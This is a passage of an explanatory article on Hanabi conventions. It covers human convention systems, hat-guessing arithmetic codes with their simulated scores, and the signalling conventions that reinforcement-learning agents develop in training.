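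A commenter on Chen's post and several others tracked about 200 games with the standard deck, using modified versions of the highest-level conventions. Even the best individual players won only about 80 to 83% of the time. The commenter also points out that errors add up across a team. If each of three players independently makes a mistake in one game in ten, at least one mistake will occur in 27% of games.

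### FireFlower's version of human conventions

FireFlower, the program that achieved perfect scores in more than half of its two-player games, uses many of the same ideas. Its programmer, David Wu, gave it rules under which hints generally mark cards to play, newer cards first. The program discards the oldest card that no hint has protected, unless it holds a card that is provably useless. A hint about that oldest card usually protects it, but in many exceptions the hint means "play".

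Some of FireFlower's less obvious rules also have close H-Group equivalents. A hint about useless cards protects the cards older than them. A player who deliberately discards a card known to be playable signals that their partner has the other copy, and FireFlower's conventions can identify that copy's position precisely enough for the partner to play it without a hint about it.

Hints can also build on each other. Suppose one player gives a partner a red hint about a playable red 2. The partner infers that the card is the red 2 and, before playing it, gives a red hint about the first player's red 3. The first player waits until the red 2 has been played, then plays the red 3. This uses two hints for two cards, but each player learns a card's full identity from a hint about only its colour.

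FireFlower differs most from a human player in how it chooses a move. For each legal move, it assigns probabilities to the partner's likely responses and estimates how good the resulting positions would be, counting what the players believe as well as the cards on the table. If both players think that a card is probably playable, the position scores much better when the card really is playable than when it isn't. A misleading hint therefore scores poorly even if no specific rule forbids it. H-Group players can't calculate all this at the table, so they rely on fixed priorities and their own judgement.

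Wu added a few conventions for three and four players and avoided arithmetic codes, partly so that the program might cooperate more naturally with people. A published summary of the program's main rules does not include the finesse or the bluff. Another program, *Raikan*, implements the H-Group's rules so that it can fill an empty seat on Hanab Live.

### How conventions grow, and what happens when they mix

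Many conventions begin as something players notice during games. On *Will's Blog*, a player who also develops a Hanabi program explains how a rule about 1s can arise. At the start of the game, a hint about 1s clearly means that at least one of them is playable. Checking the others by colour would use up too many hints. Players eventually realise that they can play all of them and trust their teammates to intervene if one is a duplicate. The H-Group has taken this further by fixing the order in which to play the 1s, so players can also send a signal by changing the order.

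Chen describes a similar progression. He first played casually, at a summer mathematics camp as he remembers it, with players who had a rough form of the finesse and took a hint to mean "play all". They rarely got a perfect score. During the pandemic they moved to Hanab Live, which records every hint and what each player knows from it, but perfect scores were still rare. Chen began learning the H-Group's conventions around August 2020, and his win rate then "skyrocketed". He already had the site's records by then, so better record-keeping can't explain the change. But he was also gaining experience and playing with people who reviewed each game move by move, so the conventions may not be the only cause.

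Written systems keep changing. The H-Group announces revisions on its chat server. Board Game Arena's players maintain their own definitions on a shared page. They were still discussing how to define a save hint in August 2025, in the forum thread *Hanabi Clues for Begining Players*.

The two communities use many of the same words for different rules. An older Board Game Arena guide warns, without giving figures, that a game in which people use different conventions is "doomed to fail". Colour hints are one place where this can happen. In the thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a player called dmpr0 warns newcomers who study the H-Group's guide that Board Game Arena players don't use its chop rule for colour hints. Players there normally give save hints by rank.

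Suppose the blue card on Bob's chop in the earlier example is the last blue 4. Alice follows the H-Group's conventions and hints blue to save it. Bob learned the game on Board Game Arena and takes a colour hint to mean "play", so he plays the card, expecting it to be the blue 2. Both players have followed their own conventions correctly, but the team loses a life and can no longer score more than 23.

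Other differences can be just as costly:

- **Several touched cards.** Under the *Convention of Strasbourg*, described on the same forum, a player who learns that slots 1, 2 and 3 are red plays all three in that order unless another hint interrupts. An H-Group player would promise only that the focused card is playable. If the three cards are the red 1, 3 and 4, the Strasbourg player will misplay the second one.
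- **Prompts.** H-Group players start with the leftmost matching card. In *Level 2*, part of a rival set of conventions, they choose the rightmost.
- **Bluffs.** Board Game Arena's *Post changes in the Hanabi forum before editing* notes that players on the site may bluff someone who isn't next to them. An H-Group player in that position would assume a genuine finesse and might go on playing unhinted cards in search of the promised one.

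On Board Game Arena, the person who opens a table can display a convention, and the site asks other players to respect it. This helps only if everyone who joins understands the convention's name in the same way.

### How much is reasoning and how much is agreement

In the first-turn finesse, Bob can't see 40 of the 50 cards, and three of those are red 1s, so his leftmost card starts with roughly a 7.5% chance of being one. If he has never heard of a finesse but trusts Alice not to point out the red 2 unless someone has a red 1, he can infer that he holds one somewhere. Each of his five cards then has about a 22% chance of being a red 1, which is still too low to justify risking a life. If he also knows that the promised card is always the leftmost, and the team doesn't use bluffs, he can be certain that his leftmost card is a red 1.

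In total, Bob gains 3.74 bits about his leftmost card, 1.57 from reasoning about Alice's intent and 2.17 from the agreed position. The 1.57 is a high estimate of what reasoning alone provides, because a newcomer might think Alice was only telling Cathy something useful for later.

On the first turn, Bob's only reason to choose the leftmost card is the team's agreement. Later, the leftmost card is also the newest, so the timing of the hint gives him another reason to choose it. Board Game Arena's guide uses the same reasoning when it treats the newest of several touched cards as the focus of a play hint.

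Other basic choices are harder to derive. Some two-player teams prefer to discard newer cards, although discarding the oldest unhinted card makes sense because teammates have had the longest time to save it. These teams also use a colour hint to mean "play the card to the left of the one I touched", and a rank hint to call for a discard. The direction of a prompt seems equally hard to derive, since one written system goes left to right and another chooses the rightmost card.

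Agreed rules can also give players more to reason about. The H-Group expects players to give all available play and save hints before anyone makes the first ordinary discard. Suppose Alice discards, and Bob then tells Cathy that she has two 1s. If both were useful, under this rule Alice should have hinted at them before discarding, so Cathy can infer that one is useless. By convention, the useless card is the older one, which she would normally have played first, so she skips it and plays the other.

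Chen says that the H-Group requires its strategies to be "intuitive and easy to remember". The basic ones largely meet this standard, because they settle details that a sensible partner would otherwise have to guess. Some advanced ones depend much more on memorisation. If Alice names the colour of a newly touched 5 and Bob would have to play at least two unhinted cards to make it playable, he plays his second unhinted card from the left. If she appears to give a play hint about a card that is secretly useless, and one ordinary unhinted play wouldn't make this clear to its owner, Bob plays his third unhinted card from the left. In both cases he can work out that the hint can't have its usual meaning, but he must have learned the rule to know which card to play.

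## Codes that address every teammate with one hint

An arithmetic code lets one hint carry a separate message to every player except the one who gives it, whereas a finesse gets two cards played for one hint because a second player can work out that the hint also concerns them. Such codes come from puzzles in which people guess the colours of hats they can't see, so players call the method hat guessing. Cox, De Silva and colleagues began applying it to Hanabi at a graduate workshop in combinatorics in 2014, and published two strategies for teams of five in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015).

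### The hat puzzle

Five people each wear a hat that is red or blue at random. Each can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another, and may agree on a plan before the hats go on. If they all guess at random, an average of 2.5 will be right.

A simple plan guarantees four correct guesses. The first person counts the blue hats on the other four and says "blue" if the number is odd or "red" if it is even. Suppose the second person sees one blue hat among the three people still to speak. If the second person's own hat is blue, the first person saw two blue hats and said "red". If the second person's hat is red, the first person saw one and said "blue". The second person therefore knows their colour, and the other three can reason in the same way. The first person's answer does not depend on their own hat, so it is right only half the time. The average rises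 to 4.5, which is the highest possible because nobody can help the first person.

The gain comes entirely from that first announcement. Shizuma (2025), in *A General Theorem for Non-Simultaneous Hat Guessing Puzzles*, shows that if everyone guesses at the same time, the average number of correct guesses is the number of people divided by the number of colours, whatever plan they follow. For five people and two colours, the average is again 2.5.

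O'Dwyer's *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* applies the same trick to a four-player game in which each player wants to know whether their leftmost card is playable. The players agree that a colour hint means the sender sees an even number of playable leftmost cards, and a rank hint means an odd number. For example, the yellow stack is at 2 and the other four are at 1. Alice sees that Bob's leftmost card is a red 4, Cathy's is a yellow 3 and Donald's is a green 2. The yellow 3 and green 2 are playable, so she gives a colour hint to any teammate.

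Alice's leftmost card is playable too, but her teammates leave it out of the count because she can't see it. Bob also counts two playable cards, so his own can't be playable. Cathy counts only the green 2, so hers must be playable to make the number even. Donald counts only the yellow 3, so his must be playable too.

### From two colours to eight numbers

The plan also works with more than two colours. Cox and colleagues use eight, numbered 0 to 7. The first person adds up the numbers of the other four hats and announces the remainder after dividing by 8, written "mod 8":

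announcement = (h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅) mod 8

The second person can see hats 3, 4 and 5, and subtracts them:

h₂ = (announcement − h₃ − h₄ − h₅) mod 8

A player who gets a negative result adds 8 until it falls between 0 and 7. The red and blue puzzle uses the same calculation with 2 in place of 8. Shizuma proves that the method works for any finite number of people and colours, as long as one person speaks first and everyone can see or hear everyone else.

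To use this in Hanabi, a team treats each hand as a hat. There are far more than eight possible hands, so the players need a rule that gives each hand a number from 0 to 7. The sender can always give any of the four teammates either a colour or a rank hint, which makes eight possible messages for announcing the sum. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on the sender's left means 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players means 4, 5, 6 or 7.

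### Recommending a move to everyone

In the simpler of the two strategies, a hand's number stands for the move that its owner should make. Each player has four cards, numbered 1 to 4 from oldest to newest. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play card 1, 2, 3 or 4", and the numbers 4 to 7 mean "discard card 1, 2, 3 or 4". Everyone works out the recommendation for a hand from the same list and stops at the first line that applies:

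1. Play a playable 5.
2. Play the playable card of lowest rank.
3. Discard a card whose twin is already in the stacks.
4. Discard the card of highest rank that is not the last remaining copy.
5. Discard card 1.

Ties go to the older card. Cox and colleagues give an example in which the sender, here called Alice, sees four hands with the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The hands belong, in turn order, to Bob, Cathy, Donald and Emily. The numbers add up to 6, so Alice gives a colour hint to Donald, the third player on her left. She can name any colour he holds, because her choice of colour has no meaning in the strategy. Each teammate reads the hint as 6 and subtracts the three numbers they can see.

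| Player | Numbers they see | Subtraction | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play card 1 |
| Cathy | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Discard card 1 |
| Donald | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play card 1 |
| Emily | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Play card 3 |

A recommendation can go out of date before the player acts on it. If Bob's and Donald's recommended cards are both red 2s, Bob plays his first, and Donald then loses a life by playing his. Alice can foresee this, but she can't adjust Donald's number to account for Bob's hand, because Bob must be able to work out that number without seeing his own cards.

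The strategy limits errors by restricting when players follow a recommendation to play a card. They follow it if nobody has played a card since the hint. If one card has been played since then, they follow it only if the team has made fewer than two errors. In all other cases, they give a hint if a token is available and discard if not. In simulations, the team often makes two errors but never a third.

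### Three bits sent and twelve received

Alice chooses one of eight messages, which carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the eight recommendations were equally likely beforehand, each of her four teammates would learn 3 bits about their own hand, or 12 bits in all, because each already knows every number in the sum except their own. An onlooker who saw no cards would learn the sum but nothing about any single hand. Alice would need 8⁴ = 4,096 different messages to send that onlooker all four numbers. The actual gain is somewhat below 12 bits because some recommendations are more likely than others, so players can partly predict them.

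A team of five can give at most 22 hints in a game. If each hint informed only the player who received it, each player would get an average of 4.4 hints and have five cards to play. With the code, players learn from every hint except the ones they give, so each gets up to 17.6 messages on average.

### Telling players what they hold

In the second strategy, hints convey facts about cards instead of recommendations. Every hint concerns one target card in each hand, the one most likely to be playable based on public information. For each card, the players keep a possibility table, a grid of the five colours and five ranks in which they cross out every combination that public information has ruled out.

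Players use only public information to fill in their tables. If Alice holds the yellow 5, her teammates know that none of their cards is the yellow 5, but Alice doesn't know that they know it. They have to leave the yellow 5 in their tables, or Alice would calculate different numbers from theirs. They can still use what they see privately when they choose a move.

The players then divide the remaining possibilities for the target card into eight groups, numbered 0 to 7. In one example from Cox and colleagues, a card has 16 possible identities and the team has already played all the 1s.

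| Group | Possible identities |
|---|---|
| 0 | Green 1, red 1, white 1 (all useless) |
| 1 to 6 | Blue 2, green 2, red 2, blue 3, green 3, white 3 (one in each group) |
| 7 | Blue 4, green 4, green 5, red 4, red 5, white 4, white 5 |

With the uneven groups, the owner learns the card's exact identity in six cases out of 16 and learns that it is useless in another three. Eight groups of two would always leave the owner with two candidates, although they would convey more information (3 bits instead of about 2.5, if the 16 identities were equally likely). The team also limits every group except the useless cards to eight members, so that a second hint can always complete the identification.

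The sender adds up the four group numbers and announces the sum as before. In another of the paper's examples, the groups are 4, 0, 7 and 1. Their sum is 12, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so the sender gives a colour hint to the first player on the left. From this one hint, two players learn exactly what one of their cards is, one from 18 possibilities and the other from 14. A third learns that a card is useless, and the fourth narrows a card down from 16 possibilities to six.

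Cox and colleagues simulated a million five-player games with each strategy. For comparison, they simulated players who cheated by looking at their own cards and then chose moves by the information strategy's rules.

| Strategy | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 23.00 | 16% |
| Information | 24.68 | 76% |
| Open-handed | 24.87 | 91% |

The information strategy never loses a life, because its players play only cards they know are playable. It scores within 0.2 points of the open-handed players, so the hidden cards account for few of the points it still misses.

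### HatBot, WTFWThat and their rivals

The benchmark tests of 2019 included two programs based on these strategies. HatBot uses its hints to recommend moves and plays only in teams of five. WTFWThat, by the programmer Jeff Wu, uses a version of the information strategy and plays in teams of two to five. Bard and colleagues compared them with FireFlower and SmartBot, whose conventions are closer to human ones. SmartBot tracks what every player publicly knows, and can play a card that its partners don't realise it has identified, which saves them a hint. The table gives average scores under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

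| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
| FireFlower | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | not tested |
| HatBot | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 (0.28%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |

SmartBot scores lowest with five players, the largest team, where hints are scarcest. WTFWThat scores higher with every added player. Even the simpler HatBot beats SmartBot by more than two points in five-player games.

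O'Dwyer describes two improvements Wu made to the original code. The first increases the number of possible messages. The original code distinguishes only colour hints from rank hints, which gives two messages per teammate. Wu's program distinguishes three kinds of hint: a colour hint that touches the leftmost card, a rank hint that touches it, and any hint that doesn't touch it. The third kind is always available. The deck has at most three copies of any card, so a hand of four must contain a card that differs from the leftmost in colour or rank, and the sender can name that colour or rank. If everyone knows that the hand contains both another colour and another rank, the third kind can be split into colour hints and rank hints, which gives four messages.

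Second, the program uses better questions. If a player has no card that is publicly known to be playable, the program starts with questions about whether particular cards are playable, and combines the yes-or-no answers into one number. Three such answers have eight combinations, fewer than the 12 or more messages available in a team of five. Other questions are about a card's identity, and for these the program sorts the possibilities into groups, with one group for all the useless cards.

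### Why the code fails with two players

With two players, the sum has only one term, so the receiver has nothing to subtract and the hint informs one person, as an ordinary hint does. The sender also has fewer messages to choose from, because there is only one teammate to hint. The following calculation shows how much information Wu's three or four messages per teammate can convey, leaving out the hints' literal content and assuming that every message is equally likely.

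| Players | Messages to choose from | Bits per hint, all receivers | Most hints possible | Most bits in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–4 | 1.6–2.0 | 29 | 46–58 |
| 3 | 6–8 | 5.2–6.0 | 25 | 129–150 |
| 4 | 9–12 | 9.5–10.8 | 25 | 238–269 |
| 5 | 12–16 | 14.3–16.0 | 22 | 315–352 |

Identifying a card from a full deck takes about 4.57 bits, so identifying all 25 cards that the team wants to play takes roughly 114 bits. The code alone conveys more than that with three players, but far less with two. WTFWThat's average score also rises, from 19.45 with two players to 24.20 with three. The comparison is rough because a player can often play a card without identifying it fully, and some of the bits concern cards that nobody will play.

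The low two-player score is a weakness of this code, since other programs score higher with two players. SmartBot and FireFlower do so by giving their partners more to interpret, such as which of several cards a hint touches and whether the newest card is among them. Programs that learned their own conventions have done better still. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022) lists a learned two-player agent that averaged 24.62 points and finished 75.9% of its games with a perfect score.

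### If hints may touch no cards

In editions that allow empty hints, a sender always has ten possible hints for each teammate. *Hanabi: Playing Near-Optimally or Learning by Reinforcement?* (Bouzy, 2017) uses all ten as messages in a larger code. With five players, the sender has 40 messages, more than the 25 kinds of card, so one hint can tell each of the four receivers the exact identity of a card without sorting the possibilities into groups.

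The exact version needs at least 25 messages, so it requires at least four players. Bouzy simulated 10,000 games for each team size. The figures below are for the standard number of cards per hand.

| Players | Messages | Recommendation code | Information code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 30 | 23.5 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 40 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

The information code fails when there are too few messages, while the recommendation code gets worse more gradually because it needs only as many numbers as there are cards to play or discard. With five players, the information code got a perfect score in 81% of games, compared with 76% for the version that Cox and colleagues designed for the stricter rule.

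Bouzy then added a search that, before each move, sampled possible hands and simulated the rest of the game for every option, assuming that everyone would keep using the code. The five-player average rose to 24.92, with 92 perfect games out of 100. That sample is too small to distinguish this rate from WTFWThat's 91.5%. WTFWThat achieved its result without empty hints or search, so the extra messages matter less when the questions a hint answers are well chosen.

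### How close the codes come to perfect play

WTFWThat averages 24.89 with five players, slightly higher than the 24.87 that Cox and colleagues obtained from players who looked at their own cards. But those players followed a short list of rules and did not plan ahead. For instance, they always played their oldest playable card, even if playing another would have made a teammate's card playable.

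The scores of open-handed programs depend heavily on how they choose moves. In Bouzy's five-player tests, a simple open-handed program averaged 23.42, while one that searched averaged 24.98 over 100 games. WTFWThat therefore plays better than some open-handed programs, but it still loses points that a better one would win.

No strategy can average exactly 25. If all fifteen 1s are at the bottom of the deck, for example, the team can't finish in time even with every card face up. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020) write in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* that the highest possible average is unknown. They found that search also improves WTFWThat under the full rules. One player searches for better moves while the others keep to the code, so the searching player can predict how they will respond. Grooten and colleagues list the resulting averages as 24.83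 with three players, 24.96 with four and 24.94 with five. More than 95% of the four- and five-player games were perfect.

Agents trained by machine learning have also improved. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report a new state of the art for every team size from two to five. Their program, Ataraxos, learned through self-play and runs a search before each move.

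### Could people play this way?

Cox and colleagues believe that people can use the recommendation strategy "with just a little practice", but concede that the information strategy is hard to use. Bard and colleagues agree on both points, while O'Dwyer doubts that even the one-bit version is practical. None of them reports a trial with human players, so they are judging by how hard the task looks.

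Adding and subtracting a few small numbers is easy, but finding those numbers takes more work. For every hint, the sender has to go through the list of recommendations for four hands, and each receiver for three. They must all use the position at the moment of the hint, because a card played a turn later can change the numbers. A player still working out the last hint when a teammate plays a card has to remember how the stacks stood before that play.

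Mistakes by the sender are also unusually harmful. Suppose that in the example above, Alice overlooks that Cathy's first card is useless and recommends discarding the second. She counts Cathy's hand as 5 instead of 4, so the sum becomes 7. Every teammate then reads a number that is one too high. Bob and Donald each play their second card instead of their first, Emily plays her fourth instead of her third, and Cathy discards the wrong card. If a sender misjudges one hand in 50, about 8% of hints will mislead the whole team. A receiver who makes the same kind of mistake gets only their own move wrong.

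A patient group could probably manage the recommendation strategy, especially with plenty of time for each turn. Its average score of 23 is well above SmartBot's 20.25 with five players, but even flawless execution produces a perfect score in only 16% of games. The strongest players of the H-Group's conventions report winning around 80% of the time, although not necessarily in teams of five. The recommendation strategy is therefore too weak for experts who count only perfect games, and the code that is strong enough requires them to maintain a possibility table for every card in every hand.

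The unsigned notes *Hat Guessing with Information* sketch codes for three to five players in which a player can use a single hint to tell one teammate to play a card and the next to play another on top of it. This would avoid telling two players to play the red 2, but players would have a longer list of meanings to learn. For five players, the notes list 24 desirable combinations but don't settle how to assign them to hints.

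## Conventions that agents learn in training

People designed all the codes described so far, but agents can also develop conventions that nobody wrote. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by moving more or less at random, plays an enormous number of games, and adjusts its policy, which is a neural network, so that moves followed by higher scores become more likely. Bard and colleagues point out that these agents do not explicitly encode conventions. Here, "convention" is shorthand for a regularity that an observer finds in the agents' play.

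A convention can develop from a chance habit. Suppose two copies of an agent play together, and the agent happens to hint red (it could have been blue) slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. Playing the newest card after a red hint then succeeds slightly more often than usual, so training makes that response more likely. Once the response is common, giving a red hint when the newest card is playable earns more points, so training strengthens the hinting habit too.

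### A small game with a code to find

The first step towards a code often loses points. Foerster and colleagues tested their learning method on a small game that shows why. Two players each get a card, either 1 or 2, and see only their own. The first player chooses action A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before also choosing A, B or C.

If both choose B, they score 8 whatever the cards are. To score 10, the first player has to choose A or C, and the second has to answer with A if the two cards match or C if they differ. The second player can do this reliably only if the first player's action reveals the first player's card.

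Players who have settled on 8 points can't improve their score by switching one at a time. The team scores 0 if only the first player switches to A or C, and 4 if only the second player switches. If the second player responds to the first player's switch but has to guess whether the cards match, the team averages at most 5.

The payoffs favour one code, because a first player with card 2 who chooses C scores nothing if the second player holds card 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the only best policy is therefore to choose A with card 2 and C with card 1. The paper also changes the payoffs so that two opposite codes work equally well, which is closer to Hanabi, where the five colours are interchangeable.

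### Why random moves blur the message

A learner has to try moves other than the one it currently rates highest, which researchers call the greedy move. In a common method, the agent makes a random legal move with a small probability ε and the greedy move otherwise. Hu and Foerster (2020), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how this interferes with communication. The receiver interprets a move by asking which hands would have led the sender to make it, and a random move could have come with any hand:

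P(hand | move) ∝ P(hand) × [(1 − ε) × 1[this is the greedy move with this hand] + ε ÷ number of legal moves]

The last term is the same for every hand, so the receiver learns nothing from it. If every move is random, the receiver's belief doesn't change.

Under the earlier rule, a player hints red exactly when the partner's newest card is playable. On the first turn of a two-player game that allows empty hints, a player has 15 legal moves (five plays and ten hints). The table compares the red hint with a rarer signal that the team uses only when the partner's newest card is the white 5.

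| Share of random moves | Chance that the card is playable after its signal | Chance that the card is the white 5 after its signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98% | 74% |
| 50% | 87% | 25% |
| All | 30% | 2% |

Rare signals become the least reliable because random moves produce them by accident as often as they produce common ones. A receiver who can't trust a signal learns to ignore it, and the sender then gains nothing by sending it. Stopping the random moves early would keep the signals clear, but the agents might then never find a better code. Bard and colleagues stopped them after a short initial phase when they trained one of their agents.

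### How the Bayesian Action Decoder chooses and reads a move

The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster and colleagues first released in 2018, experiments with whole codes instead of single moves. It uses an imaginary public agent that has access to everything the players know in common but sees none of the cards in their hands.

1. **Public belief.** Each player calculates the probabilities of the hidden cards from the hints, the discards, the stacks and the meaning of earlier moves. Both use the same method and the same information, so they get the same result.
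2. **Mapping.** The public agent assigns a move to every hand that the acting player might see across the table. For example, it might choose "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and hint white if it isn't". The mapping applies only to this turn.
3. **Shared seed.** The network gives only probabilities for each move, so the players need a random draw to turn them into a definite mapping. They share a random seed, a number fixed before the game that makes their computers produce the same draws. Both players therefore know the whole mapping.
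4. **Move.** The acting player looks at the partner's actual hand and makes the move that the mapping assigns to it.
5. **Update.** Both players rule out the hands for which the mapping would have given a different move, and begin the next turn with the new public belief.

Training then makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely.

The shared seed lets the agent explore without making its hints harder to interpret. Suppose the newest card has a 30% chance of being playable, and the network currently gives the red hint a 60% probability if the card is playable and 20% if it isn't. If the sender drew a move privately, a red hint would raise the chance that the card is playable to only 56%. With a shared seed, the players might both draw "red if playable, white otherwise", and a red hint would then make the receiver certain that the card is playable. On another turn they might draw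 "white in both cases", and the receiver would know that the hint conveys nothing about whether the card is playable.

The method also accounts for the moves the sender would have made with other hands. A red hint identifies a hand more precisely if the mapping assigns red to few other hands, so the value of a hint depends on the whole mapping.

For the tiny game, Foerster and colleagues could calculate all this exactly. Two-player Hanabi has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of opening hands, so for that game they kept a separate probability table for each card and estimated each update from a sample of hands (3,000 during training and 20,000 in the final tests). Separate tables can contradict each other, for instance by making two cards both likely to be the only white 5. The program reduces such conflicts by repeatedly lowering the count of each possible card by the number of copies probably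 in other positions.

### Showing teammates the intended move

The Simplified Action Decoder keeps random moves during training but also shows teammates the move the agent would have made otherwise. On each turn, the agent selects two moves. The game carries out the first, which may be random. The second, called the greedy move, doesn't affect the game, but teammates receive it as an extra input. If an agent would have hinted red but randomly plays its third card instead, its partner can still learn what a red hint implies about the hand.

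After training, the agents stop making random moves, so the move they play is always the greedy one. The extra input then repeats what everyone can already see, so the agents need no additional channel. They use a network with a memory of the game, which learns to interpret the moves, instead of calculating an explicit public belief.

In the tiny game, the extra input raised the average from about 9.5 to 9.97 points over 100 training runs. For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each version 13 times per team size. Their stronger baseline trains all the agents on a joint estimate of the team's future score. The Simplified Action Decoder adds the greedy moves. These are averages under strict scoring:

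| Version | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents estimate the score independently | 23.77 | 23.02 | 21.99 | 20.60 |
| Agents learn a joint estimate | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |

Seeing the greedy moves made little difference to the agents' average score with two or three players but raised it by almost a point with five. Also training the agents to predict hidden features of the game raised the two-player average to 24.02 but lowered the scores of larger teams.

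Agents can evidently learn strong two-player conventions without either decoder. Foerster and colleagues also trained a network that started from hints and card counts but had no built-in way to decode moves. It averaged 23.92 points under lenient scoring, against 24.17 for the Bayesian Action Decoder. The decoder's advantage was clearer in the share of perfect games, which was 58.6% against the network's 47.5%.

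### Two colours for the newest card

Foerster and colleagues found one especially clear convention in the Bayesian Action Decoder's games. When an agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner next played its newest card in over 80% of cases. The hint didn't have to apply to that card. White and blue hints led the partner to discard its newest card in over 25% of cases.

The newest card is a useful target because players usually know least about it. Two colours also solve a problem with availability, since the agents trained under the rule that forbids empty hints. A fresh five-card hand contains at least one red card 69% of the time:

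1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.69

Replacing the 40 non-red cards in the calculation with the 30 that are neither red nor yellow gives a 93% chance that a hand contains at least one red or yellow card. A sender who wants to signal that the newest card is playable will therefore be unable to do so about 31% of the time with one colour, but only 7% of the time with two. If the team used these hints for nothing else, the average information about whether the newest card is playable would rise from 0.47 bits to 0.75, out of a possible 0.88.

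A third colour would raise availability only from 93% to 99% and leave fewer colours for other messages. This may explain why all the best agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours for this purpose. It doesn't explain why this agent used red and yellow, since any of the ten pairs would have worked as well.

About 45% of fresh hands contain both red and yellow cards, so the sender can also convey something else by choosing between the two hints. David Wu, the programmer of FireFlower, examined some of the games for Foerster and colleagues and noticed that the agent seemed to choose between red, yellow and a direct hint about the newest card according to what else it could tell its partner.

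Human players use many hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, such as the finesse, but not every training method teaches agents to use them. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, studied agents trained by off-belief learning, which starts with an agent that uses no conventions and adds more at each level. The agents did not learn to use this kind of hint at any of the five levels.

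### What Wu noticed in the games

Wu's comments come from an email exchange and a small number of games, so they are better evidence that certain conventions existed than of their exact rules. He found that a hint touching several cards often meant that the partner should play more than one of them, and that the order of play depended on the kind of hint. After a red or yellow hint, the partner usually played from newest to oldest. After a direct hint that touched the newest card, it more often played from oldest to newest. Wu saw exceptions, but the agents' calculated beliefs showed that they followed a definite order each time.

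Because red and yellow hints referred to the newest card, the agents couldn't use them in the ordinary way to get an older red or yellow card played. Wu saw signs that the agents had other conventions for getting those cards played, but he didn't work out what they were.

Unlike H-Group players, the agents discarded their newest card by default, so a valuable card was in danger as soon as a player drew it. The partner had to protect it at once, either with a direct hint or, at least when the card was a 5, with a green hint that didn't touch it.

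The agents protected such cards so consistently that when one did almost anything else, its partner inferred that its own newest card was neither a 5 nor the last copy of a card it should keep. The partner couldn't infer this if it already had a card that both knew was safe to discard, because its newest card was then at no immediate risk of being discarded.

These inferences accumulated. An agent might learn soon after drawing a card that it wasn't dangerous, then rule out more possibilities the longer it held the card, until only a couple remained. By the middle of a game, both agents often knew almost everything relevant about their own hands. In one game, an agent's discards implied that a particular card in its partner's hand was almost certainly red, although this information had no immediate use. Wu considered such incidental information the least human part of the agents' play, but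 saw less of it than he might have expected. He suggested that this was because players need to play and discard often, and giving these moves too many extra meanings would restrict when they could make them.

Wu found most of the hints sensible and explainable, although nothing in the training required them to be. He pointed out that a team could in principle rotate through three completely different codes, one per turn. He judged the agents' opening play far more efficient than natural human conventions, but noticed mistakes near the end of games. In one nearly won game, an agent gave a hint that mainly misled its partner, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. The other copy was still in the deck, so the mistake would lose points only if that copy was drawn too late. Wu speculated that training did little to correct late errors because they lost so few points on average.

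### Different codes from the same algorithm

Training the same algorithm from a different random start can produce different conventions. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) reports this for the Bayesian Action Decoder and for ACHA, an agent from the 2019 benchmark. Agents from separate runs used different arbitrary conventions, such as which colour hint marked which position as playable, and played poorly together. *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman, 2024) also reports that learned conventions vary greatly from run to run.

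Training rewards an agent for the points it scores with copies of itself, so the agent has no reason to prefer a code that other runs also use. A code built on green and white would earn as many points as one built on red and yellow. Chance events early in training can therefore determine which code the agent learns, and once the sender and receiver both rely on it, they lose points if either one changes it. Chance has less influence with some algorithms. Separate runs of Rainbow, the other learning agent in the 2019 benchmark, more often ended up playing alike.

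### Giving learners a convention in advance

Researchers can avoid some of this variation by supplying a convention before training. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes an early example, in which a program that searches for moves instead of learning a policy was given the convention that a hint can mean "playable now". The comparison with earlier programs used the version with this rule. A similar rule for discards did not improve the program's scores.

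Bredell and colleagues add human conventions, including some of the H-Group's, to the list of actions a learner can choose from. They treat each convention as a joint action that takes several turns. One agent starts it by making a move that meets the convention's conditions, and it succeeds only if the other agents involved choose to take part, or "subscribe". The agents no longer have to discover by trial and error which response goes with which hint, but they still learn when to use each convention. Adding the conventions improved the agents' scores both with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs.

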